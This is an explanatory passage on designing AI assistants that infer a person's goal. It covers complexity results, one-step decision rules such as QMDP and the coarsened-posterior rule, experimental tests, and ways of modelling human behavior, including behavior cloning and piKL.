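Solving HAMDPs is nonetheless PSPACE-complete if the world is random. The proof reuses the formula game, but coin tosses in the world now set the "for all" variables. The assistant suggests values for the "exists" variables. The person accepts every suggestion before the last, and accepts the last only if it leaves their clause true. With K "exists" variables, some assistant has an expected reward of K exactly when the formula is true.

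The person in this proof meets all three conditions and still gives the assistant no evidence in time to use it. Competence limits the person to acceptable actions, but when every action is acceptable, accepting a suggestion gives no evidence about the goal. In this construction, however, the best and worst assistants differ by at most 1 in reward, because even an assistant that suggests values at random collects the first K − 1 rewards.

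The person in a HAMDP chooses at random only after a misprediction; otherwise the assistant's suggestion determines the action. The randomness therefore has to come from the world. If the world is deterministic, an assistant that seldom mispredicts faces few random outcomes, and planning becomes easier.

### Mispredictions and tree rank

The easiest case has a deterministic world and a deterministic person, who has exactly one acceptable action in each state for each goal. Every goal then has a single path from the starting state. The paths form a tree, which Fern and Tadepalli call the optimal trajectory tree. It branches where the paths for different goals diverge, and at each branching point the assistant predicts which branch the person will take.

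The smallest number of mispredictions that an assistant can guarantee never to exceed is a property of this tree called its rank. The definition works upward from the ends of the paths:

- A leaf has rank 0.
- If two or more children of a node tie for the highest rank r, the node has rank r + 1.
- Otherwise the node has the same rank as its highest-ranked child.

In a full binary tree with eight goals, each fork splits the remaining goals in half. The leaves have rank 0. The nodes just above them have rank 1 because both their children have rank 0, the next level has rank 2, and the root has rank 3. Whatever the assistant predicts, it may be wrong at all three forks on the person's path to the goal.

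If the eight goals are instead in rooms along a hallway, seven off to the side and one at the far end, the route to one goal turns off at each side room and the routes to the rest continue. The last fork has two leaves below it, so its rank is 1. Every earlier fork has one leaf and one child of rank 1, so its rank is also 1, as is the rank of the whole tree. The assistant should always predict that the person will keep walking. It is wrong at most once, because a turn reveals the goal. An assistant that predicted a turn at every side room would be wrong seven times if the person were heading for the far end. With 1,024 goals, the full binary tree has rank 10, while the hallway tree still has rank 1.

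An induction on the depth of the tree shows why this works. If one branch has rank r and all the others have lower rank, the assistant predicts that branch. If the prediction is right, the assistant can keep the remaining mispredictions to at most r. If it is wrong, that is one misprediction, but the branch the person took has rank at most r − 1, so the total is still at most r. If two branches tie at rank r, the person may take the one the assistant did not predict, and the total can reach r + 1.

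An algorithm can compute the rank, and the best prediction at each node, in a single pass over the tree. The tree has at most one path per goal, so minimizing the worst-case regret is in P when the input lists every goal explicitly. However, the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has too many possible houses for any computer to write out a path for each one.

A policy that is best in the worst case can also do badly on average, since rank doesn't depend on how common each goal is. Suppose 90% of the people in the hallway want the first room and the rest are evenly divided among the other seven. An assistant that always predicts "straight on" makes at most one misprediction per person, but it averages 0.99. An assistant that predicts the first room and then "straight on" averages only 0.19, but it can be wrong twice.

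### Several acceptable actions

People often have more than one good way to proceed. In the door game, a player heading for a cell up and to the right can start in either direction, so up to two actions may be acceptable. Fern and Tadepalli work through a small version of the game with the player in the bottom left corner. The best assistant makes at most one misprediction, whatever the goal. If it began by opening the door on the right, it could be wrong twice, for instance when the player is heading for the kitchen, in the first column.

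Minimizing the worst-case regret in a deterministic world is NP-complete when the number of acceptable actions is at most some constant k. Fern and Tadepalli show that the problem is in NP by bounding the size of an optimal plan. For any one goal, the plan branches only after a misprediction, and then into at most k directions. An optimal plan has at most log₂|G| mispredictions on any path, because the one-step coarsened-posterior rule can already guarantee no more than that. Each goal therefore accounts for at most k^(log₂|G|) = |G|^(log₂ k) endings, and all the goals together for at most |G|^(1 + log₂ k). With eight goals, that is 64 endings for k = 2 and 512 for k = 4. The bound is polynomial in the number of goals for constant k, but its exponent grows with k.

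The proof of NP-hardness uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause contains three variables or negations. The clauses are again the goals, but the assistant now sets all the variables, with no coin tosses. The person accepts either value for each variable until the last one in their clause, where they reject a value only if it leaves the clause false. An assistant with a worst-case regret of 0 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is therefore NP-hard with two acceptable actions, although it is in P with one. Fern and Tadepalli also show that minimizing the expected regret is NP-hard for bounded k, and they conjecture that this problem is in NP.

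The 3-SAT construction also has low stakes, because the person rejects at most one suggestion per episode. An assistant that ignores the formula and picks values at random therefore has a regret of at most 1. It is hard to decide whether another assistant could avoid that one rejection for every goal.

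## One-step rules for choosing how to help

A good assistant can be easy to find even when the best possible one is hard to compute. For HAMDPs, where people take useful suggestions and lose nothing by ignoring the others, Fern and Tadepalli found a simple myopic rule that makes few mispredictions. At each step, the assistant makes the suggestion that looks most likely to succeed now, without planning for what it will learn later.

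### The coarsened-posterior rule

The assistant repeats three operations:

1. It crosses out every goal that is inconsistent with what has happened so far.
2. For each possible suggestion, it adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals under which the person would find that suggestion acceptable.
3. It makes the suggestion with the largest total.

The assistant picks the action a that maximizes P(C ∩ G(s, a)), where P is the prior, C is the set of remaining goals, and G(s, a) is the set of goals under which a is acceptable in state s.

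Fern and Tadepalli say this uses a "coarsened" version of the posterior. It leaves the remaining goals at their prior odds, whereas a full Bayesian belief would also reweight them by how likely each one made the person's past actions. A designer therefore needs to know which actions are acceptable for each goal, but not how often the person picks each one.

In the earlier hallway with eight rooms, 90% of people want the first one. At the first room, turning has a total probability of 0.9, so the assistant predicts a turn. If the person walks on, the assistant rules out the first room, leaving seven equally likely goals. At the second room, turning is right for one of these goals and walking on is right for six, so the assistant predicts "straight on". It keeps predicting this until the last fork, where the two remaining goals tie. This is the policy that averages 0.19 mispredictions per person.

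### Why the assistant is seldom wrong

Each misprediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior probability. To see why, let M be the total prior probability of the goals that remain just before a misprediction. The assistant suggests a, but the person does a\* instead. Let m be the total prior probability of the remaining goals that make a acceptable, and m\* the total for those that make a\* acceptable. The assistant chose the action with the largest total, so m is at least as large as m\*.

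- Suppose m is at least M/2. People in a HAMDP never turn down an acceptable suggestion, so the rejection rules out every goal that makes a acceptable. At most M − m is left, which is no more than M/2.
- Suppose m is less than M/2. The person chose a\*, so only goals that make a\* acceptable can remain. Their total is at most m\*, which is no larger than m and therefore less than M/2.

Correct predictions may rule out goals too, and nothing ever brings a goal back. The total starts at 1, so after n mispredictions it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The person's true goal θ is always among the remaining goals, which means that P(θ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, or

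n ≤ log₂(1/P(θ)).

The average of this limit over all goals is Σ P(θ) log₂(1/P(θ)), the entropy of the prior in bits. The rule's expected regret is therefore at most this entropy.

For example, suppose there are four goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

| Goal | Prior probability | Limit on mispredictions | Probability × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
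| Third | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to an expected regret of at most 1.75. Fern and Tadepalli find a bound of this form natural, because the person would have to convey the same amount of information to tell the assistant the goal outright. An assistant that asked "Is it the first?", then "Is it the second?", and so on would need at most 1, 2, 3 and 3 questions for the four goals respectively. A misprediction gives the assistant at least as much information as the answer to one well-chosen question.

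The bound does not depend on the length of the episode, the randomness of the world or the number of acceptable actions. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three mispredictions, even in an episode of a thousand steps. The bound is compatible with the PSPACE-completeness of HAMDPs, because that result concerns the exact optimum. Fern and colleagues add that if some accepted suggestions are worth more than others, the bound only has to be multiplied by the largest reward for a suggestion.

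A logarithmic limit can still be large. For 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, roughly the number of houses in the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the limit is about 1,329 mispredictions. The game also isn't a HAMDP, because an incorrect block has a negative reward.

### How much better another rule could do

No assistant can guarantee expected regret below half this bound in every HAMDP. Fern and Tadepalli show this with a full binary tree of equally likely goals. At each of the log₂|G| forks, the person is equally likely to go either way, so any assistant is wrong half the time on average. Its expected regret is therefore log₂|G|/2. For 1,024 goals, that is 5, compared with the upper bound of 10. They left open whether the true limit is nearer to 5 or to 10.

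In the four-goal example, the regret may also be half the bound. Suppose the person's path has three forks, where the routes to the first, second and third goals branch off in turn. Someone who reaches a fork is equally likely to take either branch, so the assistant's expected number of mispredictions is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

The rule needs a prior, which the designer may get wrong. If the assistant uses a prior P′ when the goals really follow P, the same proof limits the mispredictions for goal θ to log₂(1/P′(θ)). The bound on expected regret becomes

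H(P) + KL(P ‖ P′),

where H(P) is the entropy of the true prior. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and gets larger as they move apart.

An assistant that wrongly treats the four goals as equally likely can make at most two mispredictions for any of them, so the bound is only 0.25 higher than with the correct prior. If the assistant has the probabilities in reverse order, the bound rises to 2.625. If it gives the person's actual goal zero probability, there is no bound. A uniform prior is therefore a cautious default, because it keeps the number of mispredictions to log₂|G| or fewer for every goal, even if the designer doesn't know which goals are common.

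The rule is optimal if the person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal and the world responds the same way whatever the goal. Such a person does the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so the suggestion affects neither where the person goes next nor what the assistant learns. The assistant can only improve its chance of being right at the current step, which the rule maximizes.

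When several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can also steer the person, and a one-step rule ignores the later consequences. Suppose someone is going to one of eight equally likely rooms and is happy to use either of two entrances, each of which gives access to all the rooms. One entrance leads to a hallway with rooms along it, where the assistant expects 0.875 mispredictions. The other leads to a path that splits in two three times, where it expects 1.5. Both entrances are acceptable whichever room the person wants, so the two suggestions tie, and the assistant may steer the person to the path where it expects more mispredictions.

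A more practical weakness is that the proof assumes people always accept useful help. If someone overlooks a good suggestion once and takes another good route, the assistant permanently rules out their true goal. Fern and colleagues use the ordinary Bayesian belief in their practical systems, so an unlikely action makes a goal less probable but doesn't eliminate it, provided the human model gives every action a nonzero probability.

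### Averaging over goals with QMDP

Outside HAMDPs, help can do harm, and some kinds of help are worth more than others, so the assistant has to consider more than which suggestion the person is most likely to accept. Fern and colleagues use a rule called QMDP. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this rule for POMDPs in general.

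QMDP starts from the ordinary MDP that the assistant would face if it knew the goal. For each goal θ, a planner solves this MDP and obtains Q_θ(s, a), the expected total reward if the assistant takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for θ. In state s with belief b, the assistant then chooses the action with the highest average,

Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a),

where the sum runs over the goals.

The planner has to solve one MDP per goal, and it can do most of this work before the assistant starts helping. At each step, the assistant only has to update its belief and compute a weighted average for each action.

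QMDP's weakness is that it assumes uncertainty about the goal will vanish after one action, since each Q_θ describes an assistant that knows θ from the next step on. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), which calls the same approximation hindsight optimization, describes it as a best case. A real assistant can't expect to do better than one that is about to learn the goal.

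This optimism makes the assistant wait too often in the two-door example. After the person's first step to the left, opening A is worth 0.455. QMDP values waiting at 1 − c for either goal, because it assumes that the assistant will know the right door after the wait. The assistant therefore waits whenever the penalty c is below 0.545. But the person's second step gives only partial evidence of the goal, so waiting is actually worth 0.545 − c, which is better than opening A only if c is below 0.091.

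At c = 0.3, for instance, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.7, but an assistant that waits can expect only 0.245, less than the 0.455 it would expect from opening A at once. If a QMDP assistant could wait repeatedly at a penalty of 0.1 each time, it would not open a door until it was 95% sure.

QMDP would make no error here if the person's next step always revealed the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who extend QMDP to two players, call the approximation "rarely tight for typical POMDPs". They show that it is exact in some assistance games, where both parties can independently work out which action stands for which goal. The assistant then knows the goal after one step, as QMDP assumes.

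Fern and colleagues make a less demanding argument for one-step rules. People usually reveal their goal through their actions, even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant has little reason to act just to gather information. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* also describes the approximation as suitable for robots that share control with a user. It cites work in similar domains where the approximation did about as well as methods that plan to gather information.

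When a QMDP assistant is unsure of the person's goal, Fern and colleagues expect it to often do nothing if the wrong help would be harmful. If some action is useful for most goals, the assistant will take it right away. In Shah's pie example, it would make the crust, which all three pies need.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares QMDP with an assistant that draws a goal at random from its belief and acts as if that goal were the true one. The QMDP assistant acted more confidently when the goal was uncertain. But in one test problem, the inferred probabilities were inaccurate and QMDP failed to help, while the randomizing assistant sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

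### Rollout and shallow search

Solving an MDP for every goal can take too long, especially if the assistant keeps revising its model of the person. Fern and colleagues therefore also tried policy rollout, which replaces Q_θ(s, a) with an estimate from simulations. Each simulation starts with the assistant's action a, and then the person finishes the task alone according to the human model. The assistant averages the results of several simulations for each goal and weights these averages by its belief in each goal, as in QMDP.

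Rollout assumes that the assistant will help once and never again. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* describes a shortcut that instead assumes the user will stop giving input and the robot will finish the task. For many cost functions, a formula then gives the remaining cost without simulation. Both assumptions are false in most tasks, but the assistant only needs estimates that rank its possible actions roughly correctly.

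The assistant has to search further ahead to plan for what it will learn. Fern and colleagues use sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for MDPs with too many states to list (*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, 2002). For each action the assistant could take, the search draws a goal from the current belief, draws the person's response from the human model, and updates the belief. It does this a few times per action, then repeats the process from each resulting situation. At a fixed depth, it stops and uses QMDP or rollout to estimate the value of what remains.

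One level of search is enough to correct the mistake in the two-door example if it covers both steps the person might take next. The expected value after waiting is 0.753 if the person steps left and 0.135 if they step right. Weighting these by their probabilities and subtracting the penalty gives the true value of waiting, 0.545 − c. A search that samples only one response is much less reliable, because it values waiting at 0.753 − c about two-thirds of the time and at 0.135 − c otherwise. With c = 0.2, it would usually select waiting, although opening A is better.

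Sparse sampling's running time does not depend on the number of states, which is useful here because an assistant could have any of infinitely many beliefs. But with k actions and C samples of each, a search to depth H takes time proportional to (kC)ᴴ. Kearns and colleagues prove that a large enough search comes arbitrarily close to the optimum, and that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

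Fern and colleagues' theorem requires a search far too large to run. If rewards are between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the tolerated error is 0.1, their formulas give a depth of 101 and more than a billion samples per action. They searched at most a few steps deep, with one or two samples, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to their assistants.

### Tests in the door game and the kitchen

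The twelve students who played the door game also tried the assistants in a simulated kitchen. The computer chose each student's goal because, according to Fern and colleagues' 2006 account of the experiments, people in earlier informal studies had changed their goals partway through, which the model does not allow.

In the door game, one assistant used QMDP with a fixed model of the player, and the other used rollout with a model that it updated after every trial. The results, with the two reference points for comparison, were:

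| Assistant | Share of actions saved | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a door at random | 25% | – |
| QMDP | 51% | 0.002 s |
| Rollout | 55% | 0.056 s |
| Knows the goal | 78% | – |

The difference between QMDP and rollout is within the margins that Fern and colleagues report, about five percentage points for each. They suggest that rollout may have done slightly better because its model of the player was more up to date. Savings varied by player, from 46% to 63% with rollout and from 39% to 55% with QMDP. The assistants saved about 65% of the actions if one leaves out the first door, which players always had to open themselves.

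These percentages compare the players' actions with the shortest route a player could have taken alone. Fern and colleagues did not have the students play without an assistant. Someone playing alone would probably have wandered a little, so the comparison likely understates how many actions the assistants saved.

The door game is an easy test for QMDP in one respect: opening the wrong door is no worse for the player than doing nothing, so the assistant never has a reason to wait. In the kitchen, the person prepares one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves, and the assistant can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake. It can take several actions before handing the turn back. If it fetches the wrong ingredient, the person has to put it back, so helping can be worse than doing nothing, and the kitchen is not a HAMDP. Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour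 ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

Both kitchen assistants used a fixed model of the person. QMDP saved 54% of the person's actions and rollout saved 64%. Fern and colleagues observed that the QMDP assistant tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the others, while the rollout assistant acted sooner. The assumptions behind the two rules probably explain this difference. QMDP underestimates the downside of waiting because it assumes that the assistant will learn which dish the person is making a moment later and can then help perfectly. Rollout assumes that the current action is the assistant's only chance to help.

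In an earlier version of the kitchen, which had seven recipes, both assistants saved only about 40% of the person's actions, with no significant difference between them. Fern and colleagues attributed the lower savings partly to the recipes, most of which used the same ingredients. When recipes overlap like this, the first ingredients a person fetches reveal little about the dish, and wrong guesses make extra work, so one-step rules save fewer actions.

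### What deeper search added

To test whether looking further ahead would help, Fern and colleagues replaced the students with simulated users learned from the students' recorded actions. They compared rollout alone with sparse sampling at two depths, using one or two samples per action.

| | Door game: saved | Time per action | Kitchen: saved | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout alone | 54% | 0.03 s | 64% | 0.01 s |
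| Shallower search, one sample | 59% | 0.10 s | 63% | 0.05 s |
| Shallower search, two samples | 60% | 0.35 s | 65% | 0.19 s |
| Deeper search, one sample | 60% | 0.38 s | 63% | 0.17 s |
| Deeper search, two samples | 62% | 2.61 s | 65% | 1.00 s |

In the door game, the largest search saved eight percentage points more than rollout alone but took 84 times as long. With two samples, the extra level of search made each decision more than seven times slower. In the kitchen, searching made no significant difference.

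Even the gain in the door game may overstate the benefit of deeper search. The simulated users followed the same learned policy that the search used to predict them, so the assistant had a perfect model of their behavior. Real players would have departed from that policy, and the prediction errors could have accumulated as the search looked further ahead.

Nobody computed the optimal assistant for either game, so the tests cannot show how close the one-step rules came to it. In the door game, the optimal assistant would save less than the 78% that an assistant could save if it knew the goal. The results for simulated users suggest that some of the difference between 55% and 78% comes from not planning ahead, but the rest may be unavoidable for any assistant that has to infer the goal.

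The tests with students show that a one-step rule can save people roughly half their actions in a small task and make decisions fast enough for live use. But the students were few and similar to one another, had assigned goals, and could usually be expected to take sensible routes. The tests are much weaker evidence of how the rules would work in tasks where people reveal their goals slowly or where mistakes have serious consequences.

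### The folder predictor

The third test used records of real office work. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built a tool that recommended three folders whenever a user wanted to open or save a file. It took the user straight to the first folder, so reaching that one required no clicks and reaching the second or third required one click. The tool made its recommendations only once per request, even if the user ignored them and started browsing.

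Fern and colleagues treated the destination folder as the hidden goal and revised the recommendations after every click. They also expanded the list of possible goals to all 226 folders. The original tool had included only folders that the user had opened before and the folders that contained them. The new assistant's prior mixed the tool's predictions with a uniform distribution, and the uniform part got less weight as the user returned to old folders more often.

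They tested the assistant on 810 logged requests to open or save files. The requests were real, but the clicks were simulated. The simulated user accepted a recommendation if it shortened the way to the right folder and otherwise took the best route. The average number of clicks per request was:

| | Recommends once | Revises after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
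| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The full assistant reduced the average from 1.37 clicks to 1.23, a drop of about 10%, or 112 clicks over the whole log. This is small compared with the original tool's improvement on the Windows default, which needed an average of 2.6 clicks.

The two changes worked better together than separately. Revising the recommendations saved only 0.03 clicks with the restricted list but 0.08 with the full one, probably because an assistant can't find a new folder by watching the user browse if that folder isn't on its list. Similarly, the bound for the coarsened-posterior rule gives no guarantee for a goal with zero prior probability. Mixing a uniform distribution into the prior avoids this problem. If the uniform part has a weight of 20%, each of the 226 folders has a prior probability of at least 0.09%, which would limit that rule to ten mispredictions.

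The simulated user also made the test easier. Like the person in a HAMDP, it noticed every useful recommendation and never took a wrong turn. A real user might overlook a recommendation or lose time reading three new ones after every click, and the test didn't account for either.

### When the assistant should ask

None of these assistants could ask a question. Fern and colleagues expected that a small amount of search would be enough to handle questions, but they did not test this. QMDP alone handles questions badly because it treats every action as though it will reveal the goal, so it assigns no extra value to an action that really does.

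Suppose that after the first left step in the two-door example, the assistant can either wait, at a penalty of 0.05, or ask which door the person wants, at a penalty of 0.10. The person always answers truthfully. QMDP assigns a value of 0.95 to waiting and 0.90 to asking, so the assistant waits. The value for asking is correct, but waiting is actually worth only 0.495.

One remedy is to calculate the value of an answer. The assistant expects 0.455 without an answer and gets 1 with one, so the answer is worth 0.545. The assistant should therefore ask rather than open A at once whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.545. Under QMDP, the assistant would wait at any penalty up to the same threshold, because QMDP assigns the same value to another observation of the person as to a complete answer.

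*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant based on this calculation. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the assistant keeps a belief about what the user intends. At each turn, it estimates how much a clarifying question would improve its later help, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with the value of acting now. It looks ahead only a limited number of steps. According to the paper, existing POMDP solvers can't be applied to conversations and goals expressed in natural language.

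Looking further ahead is not enough if the planner ignores what the assistant will learn from the user's responses. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) tests this with a task in which the user has one of two hidden preferences. The assistant makes two proposals, and it does best by giving up some immediate value on the first to get a response that will guide the second. A myopic assistant succeeded 55.0% of the time. An assistant that planned both proposals but kept its belief fixed while planning succeeded 55.5% of the time. When the planner updated the belief after each response the user might give, the success rate rose to 81.5%.

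## Where the model of the human comes from

The two-door example took the probabilities in the human policy as given. The designer of a real assistant can derive them from the task, by assuming that people do it fairly well, or learn them from records of what people did. Some of the most successful models combine the two methods.

### Starting from the task

The most direct way to estimate the model of the human is to count the person's past actions. When an episode ends, the assistant usually finds out which goal the person was pursuing, so it can label every action in the episode with that goal. Its estimate of πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is the share of visits to state s with goal θ on which the person took action aᴴ. Fern and colleagues note that these estimates approach the person's true policy, but slowly. The assistant needs a separate set of counts for every pair of state and goal, so even in the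 door game a new user would get poor help for a long time.

The remedy starts with a model that needs no data. The designer removes the assistant from the task, solves the remaining MDP for each goal, and puts the resulting values into the Boltzmann formula. This has to be done only once, because the task is the same for every user. The result, π̂(a | s, θ), is the starting point for counting.

To combine the two, Fern and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible policies in a given state. It works like a stock of α₀ imaginary observations, divided among the actions in the proportions that the Boltzmann formula predicts. If the user then visits the state n times and takes action aᵢ on nᵢ of those visits, the average of the updated distribution gives the new estimate:

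(α₀ · π̂(aᵢ | s, θ) + nᵢ) / (α₀ + n)

Suppose a player in the door game wants something above and to the right. Opening the upper door or the right-hand door is equally good, and opening either of the others wastes one action. Take β = 2 and α₀ = 10, and suppose this player opens the upper door nine times out of ten and the right-hand door otherwise:

| Door | Before any data | After 10 visits | After 100 visits |
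|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Right | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| Left | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Down | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |

The counts can capture a preference between two equally good actions, which the Boltzmann formula can't predict. The prior is useful because counting alone would give the left-hand door a probability of zero after ten visits. An assistant with that model would rule out the player's true goal the first time the player opened that door by mistake.

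Fern and colleagues found that the prior made their assistants useful immediately. They justify the prior on the grounds that the tasks they have in mind, such as finding a folder, are tedious but easy to do well. In harder tasks, people may be much further from optimal than the model predicts for any reasonable β.

Counting also doesn't generalize, because the assistant can't apply what it learns in one cell of the grid to any other. In the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a user will almost never be in the same state with the same goal twice, so the counts would stay near zero and the assistant would keep its prior.

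### Copying recorded actions

Behavior cloning gets around this by training a neural network to predict a person's next action from the situation. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. A common measure of its accuracy is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives that action a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 10% scores 2.30.

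A clone can predict people well and still do the task badly. It learns from situations that people got into, and a small mistake may put it in one that no person was in. Its predictions there are less reliable, so it makes more mistakes and moves further from the situations it learned from. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of leaving those situations for good, it has a 37% chance of still being in them after 100 steps.

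These compounding errors show up in the card game Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. Three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained clones on 46,525 three-player games from an online community. When three copies of a clone played together, they scored zero in about 71% of games. People averaged 23.25 points out of 25 in the sample of human games that the researchers published.

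Clones can also be stronger or weaker than the people they imitate in games that reward planning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate players at different ratings. The strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly below that level, except in very fast games. The weakest versions, when set to play the move they rate most likely, seem to be better than the players they imitate, because each player's blunders are different and averaging removes them. An assistant that relied on a model with either error could misjudge how much help a person needs.

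### Imitation with planning

Jacob and colleagues' solution, piKL, starts from a clone and lets it plan ahead, with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do. Let τ be the clone's policy and Q(a) the expected reward from action a. In its simplest form, the model chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

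π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. In effect, piKL assumes that people without any incentive would act like the clone, rather than at random as in the Boltzmann model.

Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, and λ = 1. If the clone is equally likely to take either, piKL takes the better one 73% of the time, as the Boltzmann formula would. If the clone takes the better action only 0.1% of the time, because people hardly ever think of it, piKL raises this to just 0.27%. The model therefore makes fewer of the mistakes that people often avoid, but it still rarely uses good strategies that people don't use.

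In games with long sequences of moves, Jacob and colleagues estimate Q with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. At each point, the search favors moves with high scores. A move's score combines its results so far with a bonus, which is larger for moves that are more likely under the clone and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. Raising the constant c_PUCT increases the bonus, which keeps the model closer to the clone and gives less weight to reward. The model's final policy is based on how often the search tried each move.

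Planning made the models stronger and, with some settings, better at predicting human moves. The strongest Maia model predicted 53.2% of the moves of players at its target rating. With a search of 50 simulations, this rose to 54.3%, but it fell to 52.4% when c_PUCT was too small. With some settings, the planning model won more than 90% of games against the original clone and still predicted human moves better than the clone did. Accuracy improved more for strong players than for weak ones, which fits the idea that strong players plan more.

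The two aims can also conflict. Dizdarević and colleagues improved their Hanabi clones with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and used a similar penalty to keep them close to human play. The three-player models then scored zero in only 0.27% of games, but the share of human moves that one of them predicted fell by eight percentage points, to 43%.

### Eight models in the building game

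Laidlaw and colleagues compared all these approaches in their Minecraft-like building game. They recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers trained one clone on each half and one on all the data, then made a piKL model from each clone.

They also trained two models on reward alone. One used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search. The last two columns show how much of the house each model, or the human subjects, had finished when building alone:

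| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | Built after 5 min | Built after 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, alone data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% |
| Clone, helper data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% |
| piKL, alone data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% |
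| piKL, helper data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took, which is good in a game with more than 20,000 possible actions (although most are invalid at any moment). For the PPO model, the typical probability is about 1 in 200,000. Picking uniformly from 20,000 actions would do better than the PPO model, with a cross-entropy of 9.9. The PPO model assigns very little probability to anything other than efficient building, so it is penalized heavily whenever the person does something else.

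The best clone predicted individual actions most accurately but built at about half the human speed. The piKL model based on it was slightly less accurate and built at close to human speed. The match in speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose c_PUCT partly to produce it. They settled on a value of 30, after the model finished 60% of the house in five minutes with a value of 10 and 36% with a value of 50.

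Each clone trained on half of the data was a little better at predicting people in the condition it had seen. The clone trained on all the data predicted people better than either of them in both conditions, so having more data mattered more than matching the condition exactly. The researchers also augmented their 18 episodes by randomly swapping block types, so that the network would treat a wooden wall and a stone wall alike. Without this step, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41.

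The piKL models plan as if the other player will do nothing, much as Fern and colleagues solve the task without an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues had to adjust these models to give every action some probability, because tree search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, and a single such action in the human data would make the cross-entropy infinite.

A good human model should also produce a good assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant against each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst. One likely reason is that a simulated person who finishes nearly the whole house in five minutes gives an assistant little practice at helping someone slower.

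### One model for many people

The clones in this comparison are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier events in the episode. Without this memory, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Memory could help because people may remember things that the current state doesn't show. Laidlaw and colleagues give another reason, which is that a recurrent model can represent a mixture of different people.

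Suppose person k has the policy πₖ. Given the history h of the episode so far, the best prediction for a person drawn at random from the group is

Σₖ P(k | h, θ) · πₖ(a | s, θ).

The weights P(k | h, θ) change as the person's actions reveal what kind of person they are. A model without memory can't update them. Suppose half of all builders misplace 1% of their blocks and the other half misplace 20%. A model that sees only the current state may predict an error rate of 10.5% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. A recurrent model can lower its prediction to 1.3% after 20 correct blocks in a row, or raise it to 19% if the first block is wrong.

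An assistant trained with such a model works with a person who behaves consistently within each episode, so it benefits from inferring that person's skill. Fern and colleagues' counts also adapt to an individual, but only between episodes. The recurrent model still needs training data from varied people, and five builders, four of whom had played Minecraft before, represent only a small part of that variety.

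### Overcooked

Before this work on building houses, researchers had asked whether learning a human model was worthwhile. Programs had reached superhuman levels in games such as Go through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, self-play is a practical way to look for the joint optimum, because both copies adjust to each other. Carroll and colleagues compared self-play with training alongside a human model learned by behavior cloning.

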